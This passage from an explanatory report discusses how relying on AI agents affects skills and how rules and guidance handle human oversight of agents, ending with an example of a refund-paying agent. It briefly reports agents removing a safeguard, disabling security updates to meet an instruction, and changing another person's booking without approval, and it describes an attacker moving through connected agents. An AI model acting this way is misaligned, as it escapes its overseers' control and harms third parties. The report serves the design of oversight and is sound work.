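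*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 55 students did three short programming tasks with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, against 69% for the web search group, but recalled less about them immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Neither group forgot much in between, so the ChatGPT group had apparently learned less in the first place.

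The effect also appears outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials on fractions and reading with 1,222 people. In the first, people who had practised fractions with AI solved 57% of the final problems alone, compared with 74% of those who had practised without it. Part of that gap arose because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those whom the AI had helped to pass. In the second trial, they screened people with an unaided test, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

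In that second trial, people who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. The hints may not explain this gap. People who had access to the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, while the control group, which also worked without help, solved 77%. More capable people were probably more likely to refuse help, and those who asked for hints could likewise have been more capable than those who asked for answers.

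A trial by Bastani and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the type of help at random. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the trial, in which about 1,000 secondary school students got an ordinary GPT-4 tutor, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The ordinary tutor lowered scores on a later maths exam by 17%, while the version with hints caused no detectable drop.

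AI access can also improve learning. Fan cites an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which AI access raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had used the AI to explain concepts.

### Learning less and losing skill

A drop in performance when AI is removed doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost a skill. Suppose a fact-checker judges 80% of claims correctly with AI and 60% without it. The difference shows how much the tool contributes, but the fact-checker may have managed 60% before using it. Trattner therefore recommends testing people on new material after a delay, and comparing them with others who practised without AI. To establish that someone has lost skill, researchers would also need their score from before they started using AI.

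By that standard, the trials are fairly good evidence that people learn less about something new when AI does the work for them. They are much weaker evidence that experts lose what they already know, because most of the trials lasted only an hour or two and tested new material. Bainbridge's concern about later generations therefore has more experimental support than the concern about experienced operators.

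The longer studies are observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. It found that signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among those who used it in place of practice, but not among those who used it alongside practice. This fits the trials, though the people who skipped practice may have been less committed anyway.

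### What heavy delegators say about their skills

In the April 2026 survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. Respondents who delegated more, judging by how automated their sessions were, were about as likely as others to say they learned more, and more likely to say their skills had gained value.

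These survey answers have some value, because people can notice when they aren't learning. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the group without AI reported learning more than the AI group, and Balepur and colleagues' agent users rated their understanding lower. But those participants were judging one task they had just finished, while the survey respondents had to judge months of varied work and imagine what they would have learned without AI.

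A person can also gain one skill while losing another. An accountant might learn to build dashboards with Claude while getting worse at spotting expenses in the wrong category. They could truthfully say that they were learning more, and that their skills had gained market value if employers had started paying more for people who can direct agents. Neither statement would show whether they could still spot a miscategorized expense.

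The comparison between heavy and light delegators is also weak because anyone who felt their skills slipping may have started delegating less or stopped using Claude. That would leave the heavy group with the people who were happiest about delegating. Anthropic acknowledges that its data don't rule out skill erosion. It could learn more by testing the same respondents in their own fields without AI help, once now and once in a year.

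### Engineers' accounts

Engineers in Anthropic's 2025 staff study disagreed about how using Claude affected their skills. Some said they were learning faster because they could try more ideas, while others said their skills were fading. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One employee worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely.

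Another explained how the loss might happen. Someone who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the fault, and in the process learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person doesn't learn this. A senior engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by programming the hard way.

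The interviews are good evidence of how skills could fade, but not of how much they had faded, because nobody tested the participants. Most of the junior developers interviewed for another study, *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), similarly said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error.

### Whether domain knowledge is enough

Some of the engineers replied that they no longer needed the skills they were losing. On this view, a supervisor has to know what the software should do but can leave the code to the agent. The fact that people outside software occupations succeed with Claude Code almost as often as programmers do supports that view. Shen and Tamkin also found that people who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it, so typing code seems to teach very little.

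But finishing a task is a poor test of whether someone can supervise it. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. That weaker understanding matters when a fault is outside the stated requirements. A tennis club's secretary would probably notice that the new booking rule ignored coaches, but not that the site stored members' passwords unprotected. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and someone without experience would have missed the danger.

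Engineers also compare delegation to earlier changes in programming, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. When new languages began handling details such as computer memory automatically, most programmers lost their detailed knowledge of memory and managed well without it. But those languages translate exact instructions by fixed rules, while an agent fills in whatever the person left open, so someone has to judge whether it chose well.

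*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking to a loss of understanding among professional developers. It concludes that working with AI is a skill people can train but don't reliably gain with seniority. It also finds that shared team conventions can help developers understand code they didn't write. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) draws on a survey of 331 Microsoft developers to argue that people must keep making up for AI's weaker ability to judge its own work, and that their own judgment can grow as they do so.

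Domain knowledge needs practice too. A librarian who has an agent program an overdue-books list still runs the library every day, so they stay familiar with its lending rules. But an analyst who has an agent prepare the monthly accounts delegates the work that taught them what healthy accounts look like. The reply is therefore fairly strong for people who delegate code and keep working in their own field. It is much weaker for people who delegate their field's own work to office agents, and for beginners who haven't yet learned that work.

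Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude. To find out how much practice is enough, a company could randomly assign some staff to do part of their work by hand for several months while others delegated all of it. It could then insert known faults into agents' work and count how many each group caught.

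## What rules and guidance ask of human oversight

A reviewer who can recognise an agent's mistakes also needs the power to stop or correct it. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to build that power into some AI systems. Governments have also published guidance specifically on agents, which is more detailed but not legally binding.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, covers only systems the law classes as high-risk. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. The article doesn't mention agents, and coverage depends mainly on what a system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants would be covered, while one that fixes a tennis club's booking site probably wouldn't.

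The left-hand column below follows the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026. The examples are invented.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example: an agent that ranks 500 job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it tends to misjudge people with career breaks |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily | Realise that they have accepted 100 rankings without opening a CV |
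| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Halt the run before it sends rejection emails |

The law requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. An audit a month later probably wouldn't be enough by itself, but neither the law nor the guidance requires a person to approve each step.

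Article 14 requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Someone may press a stop button too late, so it would be safer for the agent to hold its rejection emails until a recruiter releases them.

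Warning overseers about automation bias may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the law divides responsibility unevenly between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, and that it makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. But the deployer usually controls the overseer's workload. A recruiter with 500 rankings to check in an afternoon may understand automation bias well and still accept most of them without reading them.

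These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products under EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

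### Guidance written for agents

Singapore has published some of the most detailed guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's regulator for media and digital technology, accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends that organisations choose checkpoints where an agent must wait for a person's approval. These could include:

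- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's job
- anything the user has chosen, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. It says that letting the person edit an agent's proposed plan may be better than offering only yes or no. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require the approver to write down a reason. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default. IMDA prefers controls enforced by software to instructions in a prompt, which a model may ignore.

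IMDA suggests checking whether approvals still work by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Few rejections and fast responses may mean that people are approving without thinking, but they aren't enough to establish that, and neither is the 97% approval rate in Claude Code.

Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, chose its checkpoints by scoring each type of internal IT request on how much harm a mistake could do, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of them. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. People handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, without the agent. People therefore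 make the final decision on 40% of requests, though these presumably take up much more than 40% of the work.

Singapore's IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do, and recommends dividing responsibilities among company leaders, product teams, security staff and users. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), similarly tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. This gives customers somebody to complain to, but the deployer may have little insight into an agent it bought from another company. IMDA therefore advises organisations to cover security and data protection in the contract, and to give the agent less access if the supplier can't offer adequate controls.

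US standards work was at an earlier stage in the first months of 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on AI agents on 17 February (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). According to the law firm Pillsbury, a request for information invited views on human supervision, escalation and accountability by 9 March. The National Law Review notes that NIST's standards are voluntary. On 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced more concrete guidance, written with the National Security Agency and four foreign partners.

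### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it was too early for rules to prescribe how people should supervise agents. In its view, requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It said regulators should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters.

Anthropic bases this argument on its finding that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more, which is weak evidence that they work more safely. Its later experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, supports the argument much better. Anthropic also sells agents, and mandatory approvals would make them less convenient.

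The strongest official case for mandatory approval is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australian Signals Directorate guidance that CISA announced. In it, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. Their examples of actions that need a checkpoint include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

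The agencies' reasons also explain why intervening later may not be enough. An agent can satisfy its instructions in a harmful way, for example by disabling security updates because it was told to keep a system running. It can act faster than people can monitor it, so an interruption may come too late. If an attacker takes control of an agent, the logs may record the attacker's actions as the agent's normal work, so an audit may miss them. When an action can't be undone, approval beforehand is the only human check that comes in time. But approval can fail for some of the same reasons, especially if the approver relies on the agent's description of the action.

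GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small incident from August in which an AI assistant booking classes at an Australian gym removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. Requiring approval before any change to someone else's booking would have let the user refuse, but a user who badly wanted the class might have agreed. Approval protects the person giving it better than it protects others, so the gym's own system also needed to block the change.

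Mitchell and colleagues (2025), cited by Anthropic, argue that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy.

The agencies and Anthropic disagree less than they appear to, because the agencies don't ask for approval of every action and Anthropic supports human approval as one safeguard among several. Anthropic's objection about friction is strong against a rule requiring approval for every tool call. But about 0.8% of tool calls in its API data appeared irreversible, so a rule covering only those would require about eight approvals per 1,000 calls, and the objection to it is much weaker.

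The agencies and Anthropic differ more on who decides when a person is needed. The agencies want system designers or operators to decide, and explicitly not the agent. Anthropic also relies on models to recognise when they are uncertain and ask a person. The OpenAI agents that considered whether to keep a safeguard and then removed it give good reason for the agencies' caution. Claude Code's auto mode falls in between, because Anthropic writes the policy but a separate model applies it to each action. The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but for high-stakes actions they want a person to approve too.

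Article 14 is closer to Anthropic's position on this question, since it mostly requires that people be able to intervene and leaves the method open. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) also advises government bodies that different uses of agents need different levels of control.

### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online clothes shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. An agent reads each message, checks the order, decides whether the customer is owed money and pays. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply, because ordinary shop refunds don't seem to fall into any high-risk category. In the UK, consumer law would apply. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* explains that a business has the same obligations whether a person or an agent deals with the customer.

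IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere describes an agent that requests approval only for payments above a set amount. If every refund needed approval, an employee who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to review 1,000 a day, most of them routine. If only refunds over €100 needed approval, and there were 50 of them, the employee could spend three minutes on each and finish in two and a half hours.

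A threshold limits the size of each mistake but not the total. If the other 950 refunds average €30, the agent pays out €28,500 a day without approval. Someone could also split a false €2,000 claim into 40 claims of €50. With a daily ceiling of €35,000, the agent would have to stop at that total until a person had checked the refunds. In another of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses a similar limit for its payroll agent. The head of human resources sets a maximum total before each monthly run, and the system blocks anything outside the limits.

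| Step | What a person does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Set the refund policy, threshold and daily ceiling | Approves them before launch | They affect every later payment |
| Pay more than €100, or pay into an unfamiliar account | Approves each payment | The money may be hard to recover |
| Pay €100 or less | Can stop payments, and checks a sample afterwards | Each loss is small, but losses can add up |
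| Refuse a refund | Checks a sample, and handles appeals | The shop can still pay later |
| Delete refund records | Approves each deletion | Reviewers need the records |

Stopping the agent would be more useful if the shop held the small refunds until 5 p.m. and sent them together, because an employee who noticed 300 refunds for the same pair of shoes could still cancel them. To stop the agent safely, the shop would also need a record of which payments had gone through, so that the agent didn't pay anyone twice when it restarted.

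Payment limits do not protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. IMDA describes how a customer support agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks the larger refunds. A customer could be promised money that never arrives. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), the CMA expects regular human oversight and quick fixes, especially when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. The shop can reasonably review refusals afterwards because it can correct them, but the sample it reviews should include uncontested refusals, since some customers will give up.

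For large refunds, the approver should see the order and the destination account in the shop's own records, because the refund agent's summary could be part of a fraud. The cyber agencies describe an attacker who compromises a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies and Anthropic would probably agree that a person should approve large refunds but could disagree about small ones. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a cautious shop might let the agent sort requests and have a person make every payment. Anthropic's approach would allow the agent to pay as long as staff could monitor and stop it. Singapore's financial regulator seems open to this too. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes cases in which agents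 carry out routine transactions within preset limits.

Whether it is worth having an employee check small refunds depends heavily on how many mistakes the employee catches. If 2% of the 950 small refunds are wrong, the shop loses €570 a day. Checking them all would take about eight hours and, at €20 an hour, cost roughly €160, so the checks would pay for themselves only if they prevented at least 28% of the losses. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, though a false refund claim may be easier to recognise. The shop could measure its own rate by adding a few false claims to the queue and counting how many the employee rejects.
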